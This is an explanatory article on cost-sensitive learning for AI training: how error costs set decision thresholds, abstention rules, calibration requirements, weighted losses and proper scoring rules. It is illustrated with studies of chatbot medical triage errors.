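# Training AI on Human Feedback Weighted by the Cost of Errors

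## Error costs and the feedback that models are trained on

Developers train AI systems partly on judgements about what those systems produce. A person may label an example, pick the better of two answers or rewrite a bad one, and programs increasingly make these judgements too. Any judgement used this way is an oversight signal. Most training methods give every signal the same weight, even though some mistakes do far more damage than others. Cost-sensitive learning, a branch of machine learning, instead takes into account the error cost of each kind of mistake, which is the harm it does, measured on a scale common to all kinds.

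An assistant that gives medical triage advice, which is advice on how urgently a patient needs care, can tell someone in an emergency to wait, or it can send a healthy person to hospital. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They used 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. Among 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient belonged in the emergency department. Among 128 responses to people who could have stayed at home, 83 advised more care than necessary, usually a scheduled appointment. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the risks asymmetric, since a delayed emergency can be fatal while a needless appointment mostly uses up clinic time. A plain count of errors ignores this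 difference and makes the needless appointments look like the bigger problem.

The 33 misses should be read with some caution because they come from only four case descriptions, and 28 of them concern a single diagnosis, an asthma attack. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four cases to six other models. Those models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, 50% when they answered a patient-style message in free prose, and 21% when they had to answer that same message with a single letter. Every miss in free prose was advice to be seen the same day, which the scoring scale groups with a visit within 48 hours. The original 52% therefore can't be taken as the rate at which such tools endanger people. On 150 respiratory questions, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical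 accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found under-triage in 4.7% to 13.3% of answers, depending on the model.

Other systems lean towards caution. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbots missed 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, and that 763 of their 786 errors overstated the urgency. Whether this is too cautious depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as well as how often it occurs. The 23 misses do more total harm than the 763 false alarms only if a missed emergency is more than about 33 times as harmful as an average false alarm.

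### Oversight signals and what they leave out

Labels are the simplest oversight signal. A clinician reads a case and marks it as an emergency or not, and the model learns to give a high probability to the clinician's answer. The usual loss, which training minimizes, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right label. With p = 0.1 the loss is 2.3, whether the model missed a heart attack or marked a cold as an emergency. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that most standard classifiers minimize the error rate, which implicitly treats all errors as equally costly. For language models, the labels are example answers that the model learns to reproduce. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this instruction fine-tuning as one of three methods of post-training, which turns a raw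 text predictor into a usable assistant.

Preference fine-tuning, another of the three, relies on comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and they then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

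P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The loss on each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which has no term for how bad the rejected answer was. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.69, whether the raters rejected the answer for a clumsy sentence or for a fatal dose.

The scores reflect the severity of an error only to the extent that raters agree on which answer is better, so a terrible answer may not end up far below a mediocre one. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one. The score gap that fits their choices is log 99, or about 4.6. Suppose also that a tenfold overdose appears deep in a technical paragraph, and only 60% of raters choose the answer without it. That gap is log 1.5, or about 0.4. The reward model's penalty for the spelling mistake is then about eleven times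 its penalty for the overdose.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method on Lambert's list, suits tasks where a program can check the answer, for instance against a known solution. In the simplest version, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. A mistake in converting a recipe and a mistake in converting a drug dose both get 0, as does "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than "I don't know", which is why some developers penalize wrong answers.

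Corrections carry more information than grades because a person who edits the output or takes over the controls shows what the system should have done. But training a language model on edited text with the ordinary loss still doesn't weight errors by their cost, because that loss adds up over tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. Moving the decimal point in a dose changes one or two tokens, while rewriting a stiff opening paragraph changes fifty or more, so the style edit makes up far more of the training signal than the dose correction.

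### From costs to a decision threshold

A cost matrix is a table that gives the cost of each possible decision under each possible truth. For a triage assistant with two options it might look like this, with a missed emergency at 99 times the cost of an unnecessary trip to hospital:

| | No emergency | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Advise waiting | 0 | 99 (C_FN) |
| Send to hospital | 1 (C_FP) | 0 |

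The figures are only an illustration, and finding real ones is a harder problem. C_FN is the cost of a false negative, here a missed emergency, and C_FP the cost of a false positive, here a needless trip. Let p be the probability that the patient is in an emergency. Advising the patient to wait then costs p × C_FN on average, and sending the patient to hospital costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Sending is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, and solving for p gives

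p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. Elkan derived it for any two-class cost matrix in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). With equal costs, the threshold is 0.5, the default for ordinary classifiers. To use a different threshold, developers can change it after training, or reweight or resample the training examples.

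At 99 to 1, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Take 1,000 patients who each have a 2% chance of being in an emergency. Advising all of them to wait is right for about 980 and wrong for about 20, for a total harm of 20 × 99 = 1,980. Sending all of them to hospital is wrong for about 980, for a total harm of 980. Sending everyone therefore does about half as much harm, even though it is the right advice for only 2% of patients. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

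Only the ratio of the two costs matters for the decision. Costs of 990 and 10 give a threshold of 10/1,000, which is 0.01 again, and the unit can be dollars or days of illness. Elkan notes that adding a constant to every entry also changes no decision, and Ling and Sheng show that the same is true of adding a constant to a single column. The table above can therefore treat a justified trip to hospital as free, even though it isn't. If every trip costs 1, needed or not, and a missed emergency costs 100, subtracting 1 from both entries in the emergency column gives the original table.

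Elkan's condition for a reasonable cost matrix is that a wrong decision must always cost more than the right decision would have cost in the same situation. For example, sending a non-emergency patient to hospital must cost more than telling them to wait, and telling an emergency patient to wait must cost more than sending them to hospital. If only the second requirement holds, sending a patient to hospital never costs more than telling them to wait, so the best policy is to send everybody, whatever the model predicts.

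A matrix can meet this condition and still contain a mistake. Elkan's example is the cost matrix for a dataset of German loan applicants, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The matrix measures lost profit from one baseline and lost principal from another. This mistake doesn't affect which decision is best for each applicant, because subtracting 1 from both entries for applicants who would repay gives the correct matrix, but it does distort total costs. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer for each combination of decision and outcome with a bank that has four borrowers who all repay. Their results differ by 8 units, but the matrix gives a difference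 of 6. Comparing total costs across different sets of cases can therefore be misleading.

Costs can also vary from one case to the next. *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning* (Petrides and Verbeke, 2020) uses the example of card fraud, where missing a fraud costs the amount of the payment and a security check costs a fixed overhead. The same formula therefore gives each payment its own threshold for a check. If a check costs $5, the threshold is a 1% probability of fraud for a $495 payment and a 20% probability for a $20 payment.

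The formula also works in reverse, giving the cost ratio implied by a model's decision threshold. A model that sends patients to hospital once it puts the chance of an emergency above 10% acts as though a miss cost nine times as much as a false alarm, whether or not anyone intended that ratio. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used this to infer cost ratios from the behaviour of 18 model configurations. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a decision, and then estimated the single threshold that best explained the decisions. The method recovers the ratio but not the absolute costs, because the decisions depend only on the ratio.

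"Cost" can therefore mean the true cost of an error, which is what happens to the patient, the figure somebody assigned to that error, or the cost implied by the trained model's behavior. These can easily differ. When Yamin and colleagues stated a cost ratio in the prompt, GPT-5.4 followed it closely. The Claude models shifted in the right direction but by less than the ratio required, and GPT-5-mini without reasoning hardly shifted.

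The same researchers applied this distinction to the ChatGPT Health results. The tool had caught 48% of emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. Yet GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind it, was good at ranking patients by risk. Telling GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as costly as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly 50%, without more needless referrals. The problem therefore seems to lie more in the costs the tool acted on than in its medical knowledge. But those costs can't fully explain the result, because changing only the threshold would have increased false alarms as well as catches. The original decisions probably didn't all follow a single threshold, a possibility that Yamin and colleagues also raise. They could not test the product directly because that version was no longer available.

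### Declining to answer

So far the model has had to choose between two decisions. Many systems have a further option, abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. The number λ is the error penalty. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from giving it and 0 from abstaining. Answering pays only when

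p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0, which is plain right-or-wrong grading, the model should always answer. With λ = 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, with λ = 3 more than 75%, and with λ = 9 more than 90%.

This is Chow's rule in the notation of exam marking. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow. The rule is usually stated with a cost of 1 for an error, c for an abstention and 0 for a correct answer, and a model following it answers only when the most likely option has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates it with c = 0.2. On a yes-or-no question, the model answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. It gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96. Subtracting each exam score from 1 and dividing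 the result by 1 + λ converts points to costs. A correct answer then costs 0, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs 1/(1 + λ), which is c, so the threshold 1 − c equals λ/(1 + λ).

Chow's rule in this form assigns every error the same cost. Adding one row to the cost matrix combines abstention with unequal error costs. Say the triage assistant can pass the patient to a nurse on the telephone, at a cost of 0.3 whether or not the case is an emergency. Waiting costs 99p and hospital costs 1 − p, so the nurse is the lowest-cost choice whenever p lies between about 0.003 and 0.7. A patient with a 2% chance of an emergency would go straight to hospital under the two-option matrix, but now gets a telephone call. If the call cost more than 0.99, the assistant should never use it, because even at p = 0.01, where waiting and hospital cost the same, deciding directly costs only 0.99. *Regression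 with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of the rule in which the cost of abstaining varies by case, as it would if the nurse were busier at night.

### Why both rules need calibrated probabilities

Elkan's threshold and Chow's rule both take p as given. In practice a model estimates p, and the rules lead to good decisions only if its estimates are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted event happens. Of all the patients to whom a model assigns a 1% chance of an emergency, about one in a hundred should have one.

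If a hospital sets its costs at 99 to 1, the assistant sends in every patient whose chance of an emergency the model estimates at more than 1%. But if the model understates small risks by a factor of six, a patient at a stated 1% really has a 6% chance, so the assistant tells people to wait at real risks of up to 6%. A well-calibrated system would behave that way if its cost ratio were 94 to 6, or about 16 to 1. The effective ratio is therefore about a sixth of what the hospital chose, even though the assigned costs haven't changed.

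Overconfidence does similar damage to Chow's rule. Under an error penalty of 9, a model should answer when it is more than 90% sure. If its answers at that confidence are right only 70% of the time, each one earns 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performed badly when the probability estimates were well off and proposed replacing the single threshold with several, related to the different classes. Confidence stated in words can be even less useful. The psychiatric chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested rated their own confidence as high in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 missed emergencies, so a rule that made them abstain when unsure would have prevented none of those 23 errors.

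A model can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. In the clear-cut triage cases of Yamin and colleagues, every model gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time, yet most of the models were poorly calibrated. Conversely, a model that assigns every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but can't show which patients are more urgent.

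If a model ranks cases accurately but is poorly calibrated, developers can ignore the theoretical threshold, try many thresholds on cases that experts have reviewed, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Ling and Sheng call this empirical thresholding and stress that it needs only an accurate ranking. Yamin and colleagues recommend much the same for hospitals, but warn that the threshold stays valid only while the relation between stated risk and actual outcomes holds steady.

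Checking either the probabilities or the cut-off becomes harder as the stakes rise, because a large cost ratio pushes the cut-off towards zero, where there are few emergencies to learn from. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 1%, the number of emergencies will vary by chance from about 4 to 16, so a test of that size is barely enough to distinguish a true risk of 1% from one of 0.5% or 1.5%. Only 64 of the 576 cases in the triage study's main test set were emergencies, and all 64 were variants of four case descriptions.

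## Building costs into a training loss

Developers can use the decision threshold to apply error costs to a finished model's probabilities. They can also apply these costs earlier, in weighted training, by changing the loss or the training data so that costlier errors count for more. Both methods can lead to the same decisions, but the outputs of a model trained with cost weights are no longer plain probabilities, and anyone who uses them needs to know that.

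### Weighting and resampling the examples

The most direct method multiplies the loss on each example by the cost of getting that example wrong. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, write the weighted loss as

−c(y, x) log p(y | x)

where x is the case, y is its correct label and c(y, x) is the cost of misclassifying it. At 99 to 1, an emergency to which the model gave a probability of 0.1 adds 99 × 2.3, or about 228, to the loss. The same mistake on a healthy patient adds 2.3. Costs can also differ within a class, so a missed $495 fraud can count for about 25 times as much as a missed $20 one. The method needs a learning algorithm that accepts weights, and somebody has to fix the costs before training. New costs mean a new training run.

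If an algorithm doesn't accept weights, developers can change the mix of examples instead. Elkan proved how far to change it. Suppose a classifier decides at a threshold p₀ and its users need decisions at p*. The developer should then multiply the number of negative examples by

[p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀]

An ordinary classifier has p₀ = 0.5, so the second factor is 1 and the first equals C_FP/C_FN, which is 1/99 for the triage costs. From a training set of 10,000 patients with 200 emergencies, the developer keeps all 200 and about 99 of the other 9,800. This makes non-emergencies of every kind 99 times rarer, so the odds of an emergency (its probability divided by the probability of no emergency) are 99 times higher for every kind of patient. A real risk of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which become 1 to 1 in the new data. The default cut-off of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a real risk of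 1%, which is the threshold the hospital needs.

The theorem assumes that the negatives left in the data are a fair sample of all negatives. A developer who drops only the easy ones breaks that assumption. Even a fair sample wastes information, because here it discards 97% of the patients. Oversampling would instead include each emergency 99 times, but a model can memorize repeated cases. Drummond and Holte (2003), in *C4.5, Class Imbalance, and Cost Sensitivity*, found that oversampling often made little difference when they changed the costs for C4.5, a widely used decision-tree algorithm. Petrides and Verbeke describe a third option, SMOTE, which creates artificial cases between a rare example and its nearest neighbours. It assumes that the cases in between also belong to the rare class.

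Costs and class frequencies are interchangeable in this method. Ling and Sheng point out that doubling the share of positive examples has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. A dataset can therefore build in a cost ratio that nobody chose. If 2% of real patients are emergencies and a developer collects a training set that is half emergencies, the odds of an emergency in the data are 49 times the real odds. A classifier trained on it with the default cut-off acts as though a miss cost 49 times as much as a false alarm. Adding a weight of 99 would raise that ratio to 4,851.

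In 2003, Zadrozny, Langford and Abe proposed a different kind of sampling for costs that vary from case to case. In Ling and Sheng's account, the procedure goes through the training set once and keeps each example with probability c/Z, where c is the cost of misclassifying it and Z is at least as large as the highest cost. If Z is $1,000, the cost of the largest fraud, and a needless check costs $5, the procedure always keeps that fraud, but keeps a $20 fraud 2% of the time and a legitimate payment 0.5% of the time. No example appears twice in a sample, which avoids the overfitting the three researchers had found when they sampled with replacement. Because each pass discards so much, they repeat the procedure, train a classifier on every sample and combine the results. The method is vulnerable to very large costs, since a single $100,000 fraud in the data would cut the chance of keeping a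 legitimate payment to 0.005%.

Large weights cause a similar problem even without sampling. In the set of 10,000 patients, 200 examples with a weight of 99 account for two-thirds of the total weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 445. A weighted average over all 10,000 patients is therefore roughly as noisy as a plain average over 445. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) reports the same trade-off for weights that correct for differences between training data and later use. The full weights give unbiased estimates but are numerically unstable in small samples. One remedy in the survey is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. If the weights represent costs, however, this changes the cost ratio. A power of one half turns 99 to 1 into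 about 10 to 1, and at the default cut-off the model then uses the smaller ratio instead of the one the hospital assigned.

### Changing the labels

MetaCost, which Domingos introduced in 1999, puts the costs into the labels. It first trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and averages their outputs (bagging) to estimate the class probabilities for every training example. Each example then gets the label with the lowest expected cost, and an ordinary classifier learns from the new labels. If a missed emergency costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, a healthy patient with an estimated risk of 3% is relabeled as an "emergency" in the training data. The final classifier learns which decision to make, and its outputs no longer estimate how often emergencies happen.

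The method works with any classifier, any number of classes and any cost matrix. In Domingos's tests on a large set of benchmark databases, its errors almost always cost much less than those of the unmodified classifier or two forms of resampling. Dmochowski and colleagues note that a few rare, costly examples can't dominate the loss, since every example still has the same weight. They also note that the method depends heavily on the first round of probability estimates, because the examples that change labels are typically near the boundary between two decisions.

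But if those estimates are good enough for relabelling, they should also be good enough for making the decision directly. Waikato's *Metacost*, a documentation page for the Weka machine-learning software, says that MetaCost should give similar results to bagging followed by a choice of the option with the lowest expected cost. MetaCost's practical advantage is that the user ends up with one classifier instead of many, which is faster and, if the underlying method is readable, easier to inspect.

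### What a weighted model reports

Weights change the probabilities that a model learns to report, and a short derivation gives the size of the change. Take a group of cases with identical inputs, of which a share q_y has the label y. The model reports a probability r_y for each label, and the loss puts a weight w_y on it. The average loss over the group is

−Σ w_y q_y log r_y

The reported probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the minimum, a tiny shift of probability from one label to another leaves the loss unchanged. Lowering r_y slightly raises the loss at a rate of w_y q_y / r_y, so this ratio must be the same for every label. Each r_y is then proportional to w_y q_y, and dividing by the total gives

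r_y = w_y q_y / Σ_k w_k q_k

For a patient with a true risk of 0.10 and weights of 99 to 1, the numerator is 99 × 0.10 = 9.9 and the denominator is 9.9 + 0.9 = 10.8, so the model outputs 0.917. With two classes, the ratio of the weights multiplies the odds, here from 1/9 to 11.

| True probability of an emergency | Reported under weights of 99 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 |
| 0.02 | 0.669 |
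| 0.10 | 0.917 |
| 0.50 | 0.990 |

The patients stay in the same order, and a cut-off of 0.5 on the right selects the same people as a cut-off of 0.01 on the left, so the model works as intended for that one decision. But a doctor who reads 0.917 as the chance of an emergency overestimates it ninefold.

To undo the distortion, divide each reported probability by its weight and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

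q_y = (r_y / w_y) / Σ_k (r_k / w_k)

In the example, 0.917/99 is 0.0093 and 0.083/1 is 0.083, and the first is 10% of their sum. If a hospital skips this step and uses its usual 1% threshold with a model trained with weights of 99 to 1, it counts the 99-to-1 weighting twice. A reported 1% corresponds to true odds of 1 to 9,801, so the hospital sends in anyone with a risk above about 0.01%, as though a missed emergency were 9,801 times as bad as a needless trip.

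Resampled data produce the same distortion, which can be corrected with Elkan's second theorem. If a model's probabilities are right for a population in which a share b of cases is positive, multiplying the odds by [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)] converts them to a population with a share b′. In the reduced training set, 200 of 299 patients are emergencies, so converting back to the real 2% means dividing the odds by about 99. The conversion assumes that the two populations differ only in how common emergencies are, and that emergencies look the same in both, as do non-emergencies.

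These corrections are exact only when the model has reached the best possible prediction and the weight of each case is known. Suppose developers weight each missed emergency by how much harm the patient came to. The model then outputs 0.91 for a patient with a 1% chance of an emergency weighted 990, and 0.92 for a patient with a 10% chance of one weighted 99. The output combines likelihood and severity, and developers can't separate them unless they know the average weight for that kind of patient. Petrides and Verbeke raise a related doubt about decision trees, which estimate probabilities from counts of training examples. Standard methods for smoothing small counts don't obviously carry over to sums of weights.

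### One loss for many cost ratios

A proper scoring rule is a loss that is lowest in expectation when the model reports its true probability. Ordinary log loss is proper, as is the Brier score, the squared difference between the report and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), but class-weighted cross-entropy is not. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists log loss and the Brier score alongside the absolute difference, which is not proper. If an event has a 10% chance, reporting 0.1 gives an average absolute loss of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while reporting 0 gives only 0.10. A model trained on that loss would learn to report 0 for every risk below one half.

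Every proper scoring rule is a mixture of cost-weighted misclassification losses, although error costs don't appear in its definition. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a way to compare forecasters that covers both proper scoring rules and simple choices between two actions. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) state the mixture result directly in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*.

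To see how this works, scale the two costs so that they add up to 1. If a false positive costs t and a false negative costs 1 − t, the decision threshold is t/(t + 1 − t), which is just t. Now let a user with those costs act on a reported probability f. If the event happens and f was below t, the user failed to act and loses 1 − t. If it doesn't happen and f was at or above t, the user acted needlessly and loses t. Otherwise the loss is 0. A proper scoring rule adds up these losses over all thresholds between 0 and 1, with a weight ω(t) for each. When the event happens, the total is

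∫ from f to 1 of (1 − t) ω(t) dt

In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers show which weights give the familiar losses. With ω(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), the integrand becomes 1/t and the total is −log f, the log loss. A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − f)², the Brier score. The philosopher Levinstein explains the result in terms of a person who doesn't yet know which decisions they will face. Averaging that person's losses over all those decisions produces a proper scoring rule.

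A model trained with an ordinary loss can therefore be used with many different costs. For example, a model trained on log loss can serve a hospital that sets its costs at 99 to 1 and another that sets them at 20 to 1, with each using its own threshold. Ex post adjustment relies on this by training on the data as given, then computing the decisions from the model's probabilities. Elkan recommends it for standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods.

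The mixture, however, favours some cost ratios over others. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) shows that if the true probability η and the reported probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold t, the avoidable cost is |η − t|. A model that reports 0.001 when the truth is 0.01 therefore misleads only users whose thresholds lie between those values, which correspond to cost ratios from 99 to 1 up to 999 to 1. Under the Brier score, the avoidable loss is 0.009², or 0.000081, the same as for reporting 0.509 when the truth is 0.5. Under log loss, the avoidable loss from the first error is about 87 times that from the second because, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains, log loss gives each threshold a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. Log loss is thus a better starting point than the Brier score for a system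 that has to catch rare, catastrophic errors.

Developers who know roughly which costs matter can shift the weight towards them and still have a proper scoring rule. Buja and colleagues proposed the family of weights ω(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1), which is centred at α/(α + β). Setting α = 1 and β = 3 centres the weight on a threshold of 0.25. Setting α = 30 and β = 90 keeps the same centre but concentrates the weight near it. Merkle and Steyvers warn that the second choice gives almost identical scores to someone who always reports 0.85 and someone who always reports 0.5, because both reports are well above the thresholds that carry most of the weight.

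The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster looks best. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all predicted the same 21 world events. The rankings under the Brier score and the log score had a correlation of only 0.15. The person ranked third under the Brier score came last under the log score, after making some extreme predictions that turned out wrong. Ten people are a small sample, so the exact correlation means little, but the comparison shows that two proper scoring rules can rank imperfect predictions very differently, even though both are lowest for perfect ones.

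It's easy to tilt the weights the wrong way. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the same family to AI agents that estimate their own chance of completing a task. Its example of a cost-shaped score uses α = 2 and β = 4, and it associates a smaller α with a heavier penalty for overconfidence in success. But under the threshold losses above, with the weights scaled to add up to 1, an agent that is certain of success and fails loses 1/3, while one that is certain of failure and succeeds loses 2/3. A developer mainly worried about confident failure would need to swap the two numbers. Merkle and Steyvers likewise say that when α is larger than β, high probabilities for events that don't happen incur the large penalties.

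A stricter option is to leave irrelevant cost ratios out of the loss. If a hospital is sure that a missed emergency is between 20 and 200 times as bad as a needless trip, only thresholds between about 0.5% and 4.8% matter. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that a loss restricted to such a range is still proper but not strictly proper, meaning that the true probability is one of several best answers. A model could report 90% for a patient whose true risk is 30% without any penalty. This error doesn't affect the decision the hospital had in mind, but it is a problem if a doctor later uses the number to decide who goes first.

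Measures that developers use to compare models also have cost ratios built in. One popular measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the statistician Hand showed that for a calibrated classifier, this area also amounts to a mixture of cost-weighted errors over a distribution of cost ratios that few users would choose.

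Dmochowski and colleagues show that weighting a loss by the cost of errors can help when the model can't represent the true probabilities. If it can represent them, ordinary training with enough data, followed by the right threshold, is optimal at every cost ratio. If it can't, the model has to be wrong somewhere, and the costs determine where errors do the least harm. In their example, a straight line has to separate two overlapping groups whose ideal boundary is curved. The best lines for the two most extreme cost ratios are at right angles to each other, but ordinary training finds a single slope, and changing the threshold moves the line without changing that slope. It takes experiments to find out how much this matters for large neural networks, which can represent far more than straight lines.

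### Costs of errors in quantities

Some predictions are amounts, such as a dose or the number of hospital beds needed tonight. Squared error, the usual loss, penalizes an estimate that is five too high as much as one that is five too low, and the best estimate under it is the mean. If each missing bed costs a and each empty bed costs b, the pinball loss is a better match. For a forecast z and an actual demand Y, it is a(Y − z) when demand exceeds the forecast and b(z − Y) otherwise.

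To find the best forecast, raise z by a small amount. This saves a per bed whenever demand is higher than z and adds b whenever it is lower, so the expected loss changes at the rate

−a P(Y > z) + b P(Y < z)

The minimum is where this equals zero. For demand that varies continuously, P(Y > z) is 1 − P(Y < z), and solving gives

P(Y < z) = a/(a + b)

The best forecast is therefore a quantile, the value that demand stays below with a given probability. If a missing bed costs nine times as much as an empty one, the hospital should prepare enough beds for 90% of nights. If the costs are equal, it should prepare for the median night. The threshold rule gives the same answer if we treat each extra bed as a separate yes-or-no decision. Another bed is worth preparing as long as the chance of needing it is above b/(a + b), which is 10% in the nine-to-one example.

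Like class weights, the pinball loss changes what the output means. A planner who mistakes the 90% quantile for the expected demand will hire too many nurses. Unlike the distortion from class weights, this one has no simple correction, because a single quantile doesn't determine the mean. Developers who need both the quantile and the mean have to train the model to predict both. Scarce data is again a problem at high cost ratios. At 99 to 1, demand exceeds the target quantile on only about one night in a hundred.

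The pinball loss assumes that the tenth missing bed costs as much as the first. Often the harm grows faster than the error. A slight overdose may do nothing, while a large one can kill. The LINEX loss, short for linear-exponential, is meant for such cases. With d for the estimate minus the true value, it is

e^(ad) − ad − 1

When a is positive, the loss grows exponentially with the size of an overestimate but roughly linearly with the size of a large underestimate. With a = 0.1 and doses measured in milligrams, the loss is 4.4 for an estimate 20 mg too high and 1.1 for one 20 mg too low, a ratio of about 4 to 1. For errors of 50 mg, the losses are 142 and 4, a ratio of about 36 to 1.

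Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the best estimate, z = −(1/a) log E[e^(−aY)]. If the uncertainty about the true value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this simplifies to

z = μ − aσ²/2

Suppose the safe dose for a patient is most likely 50 mg. The best estimate is 45 mg if the standard deviation is 10 mg, and 30 mg if it is 20 mg. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the safety margin, from 5 mg to 20 mg, because the margin grows with the square of the standard deviation. Under the pinball loss with normally distributed uncertainty, the margin would only double. The exponential also means that one badly overestimated case, or one wrong label, can outweigh hundreds of ordinary examples in training.

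### Training on the decision itself

A hospital cares about the total cost of its decisions, but the usual training methods can't minimize that total directly. They follow the slope of the loss, and a yes-or-no decision changes abruptly. Raising a patient's estimated risk from 0.30% to 0.31%, for example, changes neither the decision nor its cost. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show how to adjust the model.

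The standard solution is a surrogate loss, a smooth or at least continuous stand-in for the real cost. *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics* (Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues) gives the version that Scott analysed for unequal costs. For a target threshold δ, it multiplies the surrogate loss on positive examples by 1 − δ and the loss on negative ones by δ. At δ = 0.01, the ratio of these weights is again 99 to 1. Scott proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the sign of the resulting score gives the same decisions as comparing the true probability with δ. This holds for a broad class of convex losses, which must be decreasing at a score of zero as the score moves towards the correct answer.

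The logistic loss (the log loss applied to a score) and the hinge loss (used by support vector machines) both meet the condition. With the weighted logistic loss, a developer can recover the true probability using the correction above. The weighted hinge loss doesn't allow this, because its best score is +1 for every case above the threshold and −1 for every case below it, so a patient at 2% gets the same score as one at 80%. If the hospital later revises its costs, it can adjust the logistic model but has to retrain the hinge model.

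Koyejo and colleagues extend the method to measures that aren't fixed sums of costs, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of emergencies caught. They show that the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 score any classifier could achieve on the task. If that maximum is 0.6, the threshold is 0.3, which amounts to treating a miss as 2.3 times as costly as a false alarm. If better patient data raise the maximum to 0.9, the implied ratio falls to 1.2. When a team tunes its system for F1, the relative cost it assigns to a missed emergency therefore depends on how difficult the task is.

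Decision-focused learning goes further and trains a predictor on the cost of the decisions its predictions lead to. Suppose a dispatcher sends an ambulance to the hospital with the shorter predicted wait, and the real waits are 30 minutes at the first hospital and 40 at the second. One model predicts 36 and 35 minutes, so the ambulance goes to the second hospital and the patient waits 10 minutes longer than necessary. Another model predicts 10 and 60 minutes, so the ambulance correctly goes to the first. Squared error strongly favours the first model because its predictions are much closer to the real waits, while decision-focused training favours the second because the loss is the extra wait that the decision causes.

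Dmochowski and colleagues cite earlier work on lending by Elliott and Lieli, which rests on the same observation that a lender's model doesn't have to match the true probabilities as long as it puts each applicant on the correct side of the threshold. To train on decisions directly, Dmochowski and colleagues replaced the abrupt step in the cost with a smooth S-shaped curve. They used this smoothed cost mainly as a benchmark. In practice they prefer the weighted log loss, which is an upper bound on the smoothed cost and is easier to minimize because it is convex. Another approach is to learn the weights. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) describes work by Shahroudi and colleagues, who used a neural network to weight a proper scoring rule so that better scores correspond to better decisions later on.

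A predictor trained for one decision can fail when it is used for another. If a third hospital opens with a known wait of 20 minutes, the dispatcher who relies on the forecasts of 10 and 60 will still choose the first hospital, and the patient will wait 30 minutes instead of 20. The forecasts of 36 and 35, which led to the wrong choice before, now lead the dispatcher to the third hospital, which is the right choice.

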